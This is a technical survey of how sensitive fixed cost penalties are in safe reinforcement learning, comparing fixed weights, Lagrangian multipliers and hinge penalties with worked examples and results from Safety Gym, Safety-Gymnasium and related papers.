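# How sensitive fixed cost penalties are in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

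## Fixed weights, adaptive multipliers and hinge penalties

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful or risky events such as a robot driving into an obstacle. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cost below a limit.

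The simplest way to pursue that aim is to multiply the cost by a weight chosen before training and subtract the result from the reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then run unchanged, but the weight is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine stays fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. The post's preferred alternative is to pick an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it. A later proposal keeps the fine constant but charges it only for collisions above the acceptable rate.

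### The constrained problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, nowadays a neural network. Let J_R(π) be the return, meaning the total reward in an episode averaged over episodes, and let J_C(π) be the total cost in an episode, averaged in the same way. With d as the cost limit, the problem is to

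maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode satisfies a limit of d = 25, and so does an agent that incurs nothing in three episodes out of four and 100 in the fourth. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, also mentions limits on the probability of a costly episode, on the average cost of the worst episodes, and on the cost in each state, but its experiments use the average.

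They also argue that safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If that is right, an agent with a cost of 5 under a limit of 25 has not done better than one with a cost of 24, and has probably given up return for no safety benefit. An assessment of any penalty has to count that as a failure too, though a milder one than exceeding the limit.

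### Three objectives

| Method | What training maximizes | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost weight | J_R − λJ_C | λ |
| Adaptive multiplier | J_R − λJ_C, with λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)) between policy updates | d, the starting λ and the step size η |
| Hinge penalty | J_R − κ·max(0, J_C − d) | d and κ |

Once λ is fixed, the cost limit d has no effect on training. Many papers write the objective as J_R − λ(J_C − d), as do Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But when λ is constant, so is λd, which raises every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. A designer who tightens the limit from 25 to 10 but keeps the old λ is therefore training the same agent. The limit can affect training only through the choice of λ, and Ray and colleagues point out that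 no formula turns a safety requirement into the correct weight before training has run. They add that even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent safe while it learns.

The adaptive multiplier comes from the Lagrangian method of constrained optimization, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the cost, weighted by λ, and then searches for the right λ. In the version that OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documents, the algorithm first improves the policy at the current λ, then raises λ if the measured cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below d. The max(0, ·) keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward cost. The method is often combined with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. This combination is called PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag. Some variants,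 proposed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), treat λ as the control input and d as the setpoint of a feedback controller, so that λ also responds to the current size of the violation and its rate of change.

The hinge penalty is named for the shape of max(0, J_C − d), which is flat until the cost J_C reaches the limit d and then rises in a straight line. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) added it to PPO in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and called the result P3O. Below the limit, the agent only maximizes reward. Above it, each extra unit of cost subtracts κ from the objective, so the agent faces the same incentives as under a fixed weight of λ = κ.

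*CSPO* (2026), a paper on another constrained method, notes that smooth penalties such as the square of the excess generally reproduce the constrained solution only as their coefficient goes to infinity, but that under some regularity conditions, certain penalties with a sharp corner can do so with a finite coefficient. For a hinge penalty, the smallest such coefficient is the exactness threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite κ is enough for the update problem that P3O solves.

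### A worked example

Suppose an agent with average cost C can reach a return of at most R = 10√C. This curve is the return–cost frontier. Spoor and colleagues describe each point on such a frontier as a policy that no other policy beats on both return and cost, and they interpret the slope, dR/dC, as the extra return available per unit of additional permitted cost. If the cost limit d is 25, the highest permitted return is 50.

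Under a fixed weight, training maximizes 10√C − λC. Setting the derivative 5/√C − λ to zero gives C = 25/λ² and a return of 50/λ. The optimum is where the frontier's slope equals λ. Under a hinge penalty, training maximizes 10√C − κ·max(0, C − 25). Below a cost of 25 there is no penalty, so the objective rises with cost. Just above 25, one more unit of cost adds slightly less than 1 to the return and κ to the penalty. The optimum is therefore exactly C = 25 for every κ ≥ 1, and the exactness threshold is 1.

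| Coefficient (λ or κ) | Fixed weight: cost | Fixed weight: return | Hinge: cost | Hinge: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 1.11 | 20.3 | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

At λ = 1 the fixed weight meets the limit exactly. Halving the weight quadruples the cost, and doubling it halves the return. Below λ = 1 the fixed and hinge penalties give the same result, so a hinge coefficient that is too small is no safer than an equally small fixed weight. The two differ only above λ = 1, where the fixed weight still penalizes cost that the limit allows.

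One measure of this sensitivity is the workable range, which is the set of weights that keep average cost within the limit and give at least 90% of the best return found within that limit. In the example, the cost condition requires λ ≥ 1 and the return condition requires 50/λ ≥ 45, or λ ≤ 1.11, so the workable range runs from 1 to about 1.11. A search that raises the weight by 20% at each try could miss it. The 90% threshold is a convention, not a standard of the field, but the range is still narrow at 80%, where it extends to 1.25.

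The endpoints depend on the units. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies both endpoints by ten, so a weight of 5 in one paper and 0.5 in another may be the same penalty. Such rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the endpoints, so the ratio is the better figure to compare. It depends on how sharply the frontier bends. For frontiers of the form R = A·C^a, with a between 0 and 1, the ratio is (1/0.9)^((1−a)/a), whatever the limit. This is 1.11 for the square root, about 1.5 for a = 0.2, where return levels off early, and under 1.03 for a = 0.8, where the curve is almost straight.

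A corner in the frontier can widen the range much further. If return rises by 2 for each unit of cost up to C = 25 and by 0.5 beyond it, every fixed weight between 0.5 and 2 selects a cost of 25. This produces a plateau, a stretch of coefficients over which return and cost hardly change. But the plateau is a property of the task, so it stays at a cost of 25 if the designer changes the limit to 10.

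In theory, the adaptive multiplier reaches the right weight without searching over separate training runs. If λ starts at 0.5 with η = 0.01, and the policy fully adjusts after every update, the cost starts at 100. This is 75 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.75 to 1.25. The cost then drops to 16, λ falls to 1.16, the cost rises to 18.6, and λ gradually approaches 1. Real policies adjust only partly between updates, and OmniSafe's documentation warns that the result is sensitive to both the starting value and the step size.

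For comparison, a squared penalty κ·max(0, C − 25)² settles at a cost of about 25.5 when κ = 1 and 25.05 when κ = 10. As κ grows, the cost approaches the limit of 25 from above but never reaches it.

### When the frontier is straight

Fixed weights work well on the square-root frontier because every point on it is the unique best choice for some λ. Suppose instead that R = 2C for costs from 0 to 100, again with d = 25. The best choice is then the maximum cost of 100 for any weight below 2, and zero cost, with zero return, for any weight above 2. At λ = 2 all costs score the same, so the objective does not favour 25 over 100, and no workable range of weights remains. The constrained solution is only one of many policies tied for best at this optimal multiplier, so the equivalence often claimed there between the constrained and fixed-weight problems holds only in that limited sense.

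Straight stretches are not exotic. Imagine a reckless policy with cost 100 and return 200, and an inert one with cost 0 and return 0. An agent that follows the reckless policy in a quarter of its episodes has an average cost of 25 and a return of 50, which lies on the line between them. (It also complies with the limit while every fourth episode, on average, costs 100.)

A hinge coefficient above 2 still selects C = 25 on this frontier, because return rises up to the limit and the penalty outweighs any further gain beyond it. The adaptive multiplier does less well. When λ is above 2, the cost is 0 and λ falls slowly; when λ is below 2, the cost is 100 and λ rises three times as fast. The cost averages about 25 over many updates, but the final policy has a cost of either 0 or 100. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the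 general point with an example in which no linear combination of rewards induces the desired policy, so classical Lagrangian methods can fail along with fixed weights. They instead include the current multiplier in the agent's observations and keep updating it while the agent runs.

A similar jump appears in practice, though its cause may be different. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a different kind of safe learner, based on survival rather than a cost budget. On CarButton, a task in which a wheeled robot presses buttons among obstacles, the variant with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or lost its reward.

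### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two related suites of simulated robots. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 18 constrained environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities. The robots are Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The tasks are to reach a marked place (Goal), press the highlighted button (Button) or move a box to a marked place (Push). The obstacles include hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Their layout changes randomly every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route.

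By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 to every other step. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and set the cost limit d to 25, so an agent may spend up to 2.5% of its time in unsafe interactions. Safety Gym leaves the choice of limit to the experimenter, but papers from 2026 still use 25.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt its predecessor, Safety Gym, after a software component the older suite relied on had lost support, and added robots and tasks. Its navigation tasks continue those of Safety Gym and include Circle, in which the robot earns reward by moving along a circle but must not cross certain walls. In its velocity tasks, simulated walkers and runners such as Hopper and HalfCheetah earn reward for moving forward fast and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit. Reward and cost in a velocity task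 thus both depend on speed, whereas a navigating robot can sometimes avoid a hazard by taking a slightly longer route.

A cost limit of 25 requires only a small change in behavior on some tasks, but on others the agent has to learn a different way of moving. Ji, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and reported its cost as a multiple of the limit. The multiple ranged from 1.3 (Doggo pushing a box) to 33 (Doggo circling) on the 20 single-agent navigation tasks they list, and from 6.6 to 38 on the six velocity tasks.

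The tasks use shaped rewards, which are given for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the return can turn negative if the robot moves far enough from the goal. The 90% rule in the workable range makes sense only where the best return within the limit is positive.

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a library of algorithms rather than a set of tasks. It collects dozens of methods in one code base, with PPO-Lagrangian and its feedback-control variants under one heading and P3O under another, "penalty function". A shared code base makes comparisons cleaner, because two implementations of the same algorithm can differ more than two different algorithms do. Newer suites keep the same basic design. *CRAX* (2026), for instance, varies the difficulty of a task by adjusting its cost limit.

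### Four tests for a hard constraint

A hard constraint holds no matter how much reward the agent could gain by breaking it. All three objectives trade reward against cost at some finite rate, so none is a hard constraint by construction. A penalty might still behave like one in practice, and four tests define what that would mean.

Raising the coefficient further should leave the return about unchanged. In the square-root example, the hinge penalty passes this test because κ = 10 gives the same return as κ = 1, while the fixed weight fails. The stable return must also be high enough to be worth having. Fixed weights of 100 and 1,000 give nearly the same return, but only because both give almost none.

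Every seed (a training run with its own random initialization) should stay within the limit, but papers usually report the mean over three to ten seeds. Two runs with costs of 10 and 40 have a mean of 25 and would pass as compliant in a table. The ideal hinge solution puts the cost exactly at the limit, so even small, symmetrical training noise would leave about half the seeds above it. Adaptive multipliers also target the limit, and Spoor and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design".

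Individual episodes should also stay within the limit, but none of the three objectives requires this, because they penalize J_C, which is already an average over episodes. Even the hinge adds no penalty for an episode with a cost of 100 if enough low-cost episodes offset it. To penalize such an episode, the agent has to track the cost it has accumulated so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this running total to the state and penalizes every episode that breaks the limit. In that setting, a large enough finite coefficient guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit, while an infinite coefficient corresponds to forbidding any episode from breaking it.

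Finally, the same coefficient should work when the limit or the task changes. On the square-root frontier, the correct fixed weight is 5/√d, which is 0.5 for a limit of 100 and 2.5 for a limit of 4, and neither weight works for the other limit. A hinge coefficient of 2.5 works for both limits and all those in between. A change of task can make either penalty fail. If the frontier becomes R = 30√C, the threshold at d = 25 rises from 1 to 3, and with a hinge coefficient of 2.5 the cost settles at 36, above the limit.

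An experimenter running this last test has to choose the new limit carefully. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a uniform limit of 20 across the Safety-Gymnasium tasks pushed every method's returns on Push and Button close to zero, which made the methods impossible to tell apart. PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true costs met the limit on average, with costs of 19.8 on Push and 18.5 on Button, but its returns of 1.81 and 2.62 left little basis for judging the penalty.

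## Early comparisons with hand-chosen penalties, 2017 to 2021

When Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019, they already treated the weakness of fixed penalties as an observed fact. They wrote that an agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small and "may fail to learn anything" if it is too severe, and they cited three earlier papers as evidence. Their own experiments covered PPO, a closely related algorithm called TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), with three seeds in each of the 18 constrained environments. PPO and TRPO ignored the cost, which amounts to a fixed penalty weight of zero, and no run used any other fixed weight. The case against fixed penalties on Safety Gym therefore rested on experiments with other tasks and costs.

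### Weights of 1, 5 and 50

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran the most direct of those experiments in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which introduced CPO. CPO computes a new cost weight at every policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. To compare this with a constant weight, they also used TRPO to train agents on the reward minus 1, 5 or 50 times the cost.

They describe a task called Ant-Circle, in which a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle with a radius of 10 units but incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends more than 3 units to either side of the center line. A compliant ant therefore has to stay in a strip 6 units wide, which excludes most of the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant maximized its reward and incurred "massive constraint costs". With a weight of 5, it minimized cost and never learned to earn any reward.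 CPO kept the cost close to the limit of 10.

So a designer whose penalty weight is off by a factor of five can get a useless agent, whether the weight is too low or too high. Any workable weight for this task lies between 1 and 5, but how wide the workable range is remains unclear. It might run from 1.1 to 4.5, in which case the next guess would probably have hit it. It might also be very narrow, or empty, as on the straight frontier described earlier. Runs at 2 and 3 would have done much to settle this.

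Two details make the numbers harder to reuse. Achiam and colleagues used five seeds for the Point robot and ten for the others in their main comparison, but give no seed count for the fixed-penalty runs. The weights also multiply the sum of the true cost and a learned estimate of the probability that the ant will enter the forbidden area within the next 20 steps, so a weight of 5 is a heavier penalty than it would be on the true cost alone.

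### Four weights on six robots

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, covered more tasks. Their method, RCPO, is an adaptive multiplier that starts at zero. They compared it with PPO under fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on six simulated robots rewarded mainly for moving forward. The cost was the torque the robot applied to its motors, and the limit was an average of 25%. Each run lasted one million steps. They do not say how many seeds they used.

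The table gives the final return, with average torque in brackets. Torque below 25% meets the limit.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 65.1 (37.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24%) |
| Walker2d | 3364.1 (24.6%) | 3198.9 (28.4%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 266.1 (17.8%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2610.7 (31.5%) | 1768.2 (31.4%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 329.4 (14.3%) | 1138.5 (26%) |
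| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 617.1 (28.1%) | 1151.8 (28.5%) | 119.4 (30.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 (37.8%) | 2462.3 (40.8%) | −0.4 (13.87%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1313.1 (36.7%) | 1233.5 (35.9%) | 1012.2 (16.6%) | 957.2 (16.7%) | 1031.5 (15.2%) |

No fixed weight met the torque limit on all six robots. A weight of 0.1 met it on four and a weight of 100 on five. RCPO met it on only three but missed by less than two percentage points on the rest, which Tessler and colleagues count as near feasible. The fixed weights gave much lower returns. On HalfCheetah, weights of 0.1 and 100 both gave no return, while RCPO returned 1547.1 but slightly exceeded the limit. On Swimmer, the only fixed weight that met the limit returned 11.7, compared with 72.7 for RCPO.

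On Walker2d, by contrast, PPO with no penalty already meets the limit, with a return of 3364.1. RCPO and the fixed weights of 0.1 and 100 all lose most of that return. A weight of 0.00001 keeps 95% of it, but the torque rises to 28.4%. Tessler and colleagues concede that RCPO is not the best method on this robot, and they call the comparison with λ = 0.1 on Hopper unclear.

On Ant, weights of 0.1 and 100 both keep torque within the limit and reach 98% and 93% of the return of RCPO, the best method that complies. That two weights a thousandfold apart both work suggests that fixed weights are not always sensitive. The result may be less useful than it sounds, though, because rewards for such robots often include a bonus for every step without a fall (Tessler and colleagues mention one for Humanoid). An ant could therefore earn a return near 1,000 by standing still. RCPO's torque of 15.2%, far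 below the limit, is consistent with this explanation.

Tessler and colleagues attribute the differences between robots partly to the scale of the return, because an agent that can earn a large return needs a larger penalty to change its behavior. Scale matters, but it doesn't explain this table very well. A weight of 0.1 is enough to stop HalfCheetah, which earns nearly 3,000 without a penalty, but not to bring Swimmer, which earns 94.4, under the limit.

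Some of the differences are probably noise. A weight of 0.00001 should train nearly the same agent as a weight of zero, but on Hopper the return at 0.00001 is a third lower than at zero, and on Swimmer the torque is seven percentage points higher. Gaps this large between almost identical settings suggest that a single entry in the table could be off by a similar amount.

The Humanoid results also point to incomplete training. If policies were exactly optimal, a heavier weight could never raise the cost or the return. Yet Humanoid's return nearly doubles when the weight goes from 0.00001 to 0.1, and its torque is higher at a weight of 100 than with no penalty. These runs ended well short of the optimum for their weights, so the results reflect the penalty's effect on a million steps of learning more than its effect on the optimal policy.

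### Too much penalty too early

Tessler and colleagues also suggest why a heavy penalty might interfere with learning. An untrained agent earns little reward until it improves, but it can often cut its cost immediately by keeping still. A weight that would suit a trained agent may therefore be so heavy for an untrained one that it learns to keep still and never improves. They call this explanation plausible but do not test it. It would account for the ant that learned nothing at a weight of 5.

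A run with an adaptive multiplier by Achiam and colleagues supports the idea that the right weight changes during training. On Ant-Circle, the agent roughly met the cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier had not yet risen enough. A constant weight has to keep the ant inside the strip both when it can barely move, which takes hardly any penalty, and when it can run, which takes a substantial one.

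If this is the main problem, an adaptive weight may not solve it. Ray and colleagues found that PPO without constraints taught Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot, to walk well. PPO-Lagrangian kept the cost near the limit, but its return on the Doggo tasks, averaged over tasks and seeds, was 0.0 times that of PPO. On the Point robot, which does not have to learn to walk, the figure was 0.35. The adaptive penalty failed on Doggo in much the same way as the fixed weight of 5 did on the ant.

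On Doggo, CPO earned 0.55 times PPO's return but still exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did. Across all 18 environments, its average excess over the limit was 59% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier finding that CPO enforces constraints better than Lagrangian methods. They had left out the learned cost estimate used in the 2017 version, and they attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO's updates on tasks harder than those of 2017. Whatever the cause, the ranking of two constrained methods reversed when the tasks changed, which is a good reason not to assume that the result for weights of 1 and 5 carries over to Safety Gym.

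### Wider penalty zones

Ray and colleagues also cite *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which is often hard to compare with the other papers in this debate because it varied something other than the penalty weight. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues wanted an agent that never breaks a constraint, even during training. They used four tasks in which an object has to reach a target without leaving a bounded region. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that follows a moving target. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, it fires thrusters to steer a ship to a fixed target. The episode ends if the object leaves the region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

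They proposed a safety layer, which checks each action before the agent takes it. The layer uses a learned linear model to predict how the action will change the distance to each boundary. If the predicted distance is too small, the layer substitutes the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe. As an alternative, they tested a penalty zone along the boundaries. They fixed the penalty at −1 in the Ball tasks and −1,000 in the Spaceship tasks to match the scale of the reward. They varied only the width of the zone, running ten seeds at each of 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.2 and 0.23.

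These widths are large compared with the space available. The ball in Ball-3D moves inside a cube with sides of length 1, so a zone of 0.08 leaves 59% of the volume free of penalty and a zone of 0.23 leaves only 16%. Yet at every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. Violations showed no clear trend as the zone widened, and the best width differed from task to task. The best zone improved on having no penalty in the Ball tasks but did worse than no penalty in the Spaceship tasks, with highly negative returns. Agents with the safety layer had no violations in any task or seed.

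This is good evidence that a designer cannot easily choose a penalty zone by intuition, and ten seeds per setting is more than the other experiments report. It is little evidence about sensitivity to the fixed cost weight, because nobody tried −10 in the Ball tasks or −100 in the Spaceship tasks. No learned penalty can meet the criterion either, since, as Dalal and colleagues point out, an agent has to violate a constraint repeatedly before a negative reward can teach it to stop. The safety layer had an advantage because its model had already been fitted to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of those episodes could also end in violations, but the comparison counts only later ones.

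A larger penalty might even have caused more crashes. Roy, Girgis and colleagues note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that negative rewards can encourage an agent to end the episode as soon as possible. A spaceship that loses 1,000 points for each step in the zone can stop the losses by hitting the wall. Dalal and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but it would fit the highly negative returns. The same incentive could also explain why Humanoid did so badly at a weight of 100, if falling over ended the episode and stopped the penalties. In tasks where the agent can end the episode early, raising the weight can change what the agent tries to do as well as how cautious it is.

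### Several constraints at once

The experiments described so far all used one cost and one weight. Roy and colleagues, who worked on computer-controlled characters for video games, tested several requirements at once. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty, which the agent received at every step in which it failed to do what that requirement called for.

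They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent per combination for three million steps. They then evaluated each agent over 1,000 episodes.

| Constraints | Weight settings | Settings that met every constraint and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the marker | 7 | many of the 7 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 (4%) |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

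With the marker constraint alone, agents met the requirement at all seven weights and performed well at weights from 0.1 to 2. This twentyfold range might extend lower, since 0.1 was the lowest weight tested. With lava added, most agents either broke a constraint or navigated poorly. With all three constraints, none of the 343 agents performed well while meeting every requirement.

A full grid search grows exponentially with the number of constraints because each value of a new weight has to be tried with every combination of the others. With n values per weight and K constraints, the grid has nᴷ settings. Seven values per weight require 7 runs for one constraint, 343 for three and 2,401 for four. The 343 runs take about a billion training steps in total.

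A designer cannot reliably avoid this growth by tuning one weight at a time, which would take only 21 runs for three constraints, because the right value for each weight can depend on the others. All the penalties compete with the same reward, and a change in behavior that satisfies one constraint may make another easier or harder to meet. In the 49-run grid, the two successful settings were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, while 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0 both failed. Changing one weight by a factor of 2 or 2.5 was therefore enough to turn either success into a failure, though luck may have played a part because each setting was run only once.

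The falling success rate partly reflects arithmetic. If two of the seven values worked for each weight, regardless of the other weights, then 2 of 7 settings would succeed with one constraint, 4 of 49 with two, and 8 of 343 with three. The success rate would drop from 29% to 2%, but the number of successful settings would rise. In the experiment that number fell to zero, so the decline must have had another cause as well.

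One possible reason for the drop from seven compliant settings out of seven to two good ones out of 49 is that the added constraints were harder. Roy and colleagues say that avoiding lava interferes with the main task much more than looking at the marker does. They ran no search with lava alone, so the effect of having more constraints can't be separated from the effect of having a tougher one. The search with three constraints found no suitable weights, but some could lie between the grid points. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a smarter search would make finding suitable weights somewhat easier.

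The growth in the search matters less for the standard benchmarks. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of obstacle, but Ray and colleagues added up all unsafe interactions into a single cost with a single limit. A designer who does the same has only one weight to find, but must treat a broken vase and an entry into a hazard zone as interchangeable.

### Gaps between the tested weights

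None of these experiments measured how wide the range of workable penalty weights is. Measuring it requires testing weights close enough together to locate both ends, and running each with enough seeds to tell a bad weight from an unlucky run.

| Experiment | Nonzero weights tried for each cost | Ratio between neighboring weights | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | 1, 5, 50 | 5 and 10 | not stated |
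| Tessler and colleagues | 0.00001, 0.1, 100 | 10,000 and 1,000 | not stated |
| Dalal and colleagues | one per task | none | 10 |
| Roy and colleagues | seven, from 0.1 to 10 | about 2 on average | 1 |

On the square-root frontier in the earlier example, the highest workable weight is only 1.11 times the lowest. A range that narrow could fall between any two neighboring weights in the table, but so could a much wider one. On HalfCheetah, every weight from 0.001 to 0.05 might have worked, and the results of Tessler and colleagues would not show it. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a workable fixed weight takes three attempts to find or thirty.

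The early comparisons tested a method that adjusts its penalty weight throughout training against a few constants chosen in advance. None refined the constants based on results, as a practitioner would by trying 2 or 3 after finding that 1 was too low and 5 too high. The comparisons therefore show that a careless guess performs badly, but not how much work it takes to find a good weight. They also kept each task's cost limit unchanged while varying the penalty, so they don't show how far a weight tuned for one limit would miss another. Researchers later ran a much denser search, with 25 fixed weights on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

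## Twenty-five fixed weights on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the denser search in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first version, from October 2025, covered four navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

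For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO agents in OmniSafe at 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run. Each weight is about 21% larger than the one before, so a workable range as narrow as the one on the square-root frontier could still fall between two neighboring weights. Spoor and colleagues averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted both against the weight, in what they call a λ-profile.

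For each task and cost limit, they used the task's profile to find λ*, the weight at which the cost curve crosses the limit. They then trained ten new agents with the weight fixed at λ*, ten with the gradient update of PPO-Lagrangian, and ten with a PID update, the feedback-control variant. The limits were 25 and 10 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the velocity tasks. Including the ten runs at each of the 25 fixed weights, that makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

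Each run took about 23 CPU core-hours, and the whole study took about 57,000, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. Sweeping the fixed weights for a single task therefore takes about 5,750 core-hours, while ten runs with an adaptive multiplier take 230. But the same sweep can be used for every cost limit on that task.

### What a weight of 1 means

The weights in this study are not the λ of J_R − λJ_C. PPO improves a policy by following a gradient, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises some quantity fastest. The length of the gradient is the rate at which the quantity rises. Spoor and colleagues use one gradient for return and one for cost, and they rescale the cost gradient to the length of the return gradient before applying the weight:

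update direction = (1 − u)·∇J_R − u·β·∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

At λ = 1, u is one half and the return and cost gradients have equal influence on the update. At λ = 3, cost has three times as much influence as return. Dividing the expression by 1 − u gives ∇J_R − λβ∇J_C, so the raw cost weight is λβ. Because β changes as the agent learns, a constant λ keeps the influence of cost relative to return constant but lets the raw cost weight change.

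The normalization technique comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, which tested it with an adaptive multiplier on a task where the Point robot drives to a goal. The tests multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10, which changes the required multiplier by the same factor. Without normalization, the three reward scales produced very different learning curves, and at the largest scale the multiplier had not reached its final value by the end of training. With normalization, the curves were nearly identical.

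Normalization makes tasks easier to compare but hides much of the sensitivity that a designer who simply subtracts a weighted cost would face. On an ideal frontier, the correct raw weight equals the slope of return against cost. Walker2d's average return rises from about 2,669 at a cost of 3 to 3,128 at a cost of 23, a slope of roughly 23. On Button, return reaches at most about 30 while cost runs to about 150, so the average slope is near 0.2. These estimates are crude (the two Walker2d points come from different training methods), but they suggest that the raw weight for Walker2d is about a hundred times the one for Button. The normalized λ* at a limit of 25 is 1.19 for Walker2d and 4.33 for Button, so after normalization Button has the larger weight, by a factor of less than four.

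The factor u makes the coefficients of the two gradients add up to 1, so a heavy weight shifts the balance between them without producing oversized steps. With an ordinary penalty, a weight of 100 can make the updates very large and destabilize learning. This instability may have caused some of the failures at high weights in the earlier experiments, and the sweep would not reproduce those failures.

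β also affects the range of usable weights within a task. If β were exact at every update, the weighted return and cost gradients could cancel only at λ = 1, where they would be equally long. With λ below 1, every sufficiently small update would raise the return, however costly the policy had become, and with λ above 1, every such update would lower the cost, however little return remained. In both cases, the agent would never settle on a compromise unless one of the gradients vanished.

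Real training is less abrupt, because it estimates the gradients from noisy batches and stops after a fixed number of steps. Noise gives even a vanishing gradient some measured length, so β stays finite and a balance can exist at other weights. Still, all four velocity tasks look somewhat like the idealized case, with λ* above 1 for the strict limit of 25 and below 1 for the loose limit of 400. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* says that the normalization pushes λ* towards 1. This is convenient for an adaptive multiplier, because 1 becomes an obvious starting value, but it complicates a study of fixed weights. Part of the sharp change in behavior near 1 may come from the normalization, and a raw weight might act more gradually within each task but vary far more between tasks. Nobody has tested this by running the same sweep without normalization.

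### Three shapes of frontier

Plotting return against cost for all the weights gives a measured return–cost frontier. It shows what PPO learned in 35 million steps, which may be worse than what is possible. Spoor and colleagues describe three frontier shapes in detail.

On Circle, return rises steeply until cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. The usual limit of 25 is just past this bend, so reducing cost from 25 to 20 loses little return, but reducing it to 10 loses a lot. This resembles the frontier with a corner, where a range of weights produces nearly the same policy. At a limit of 25, some error in the weight should therefore have little effect on Circle, though mostly while cost stays at 20 or above.

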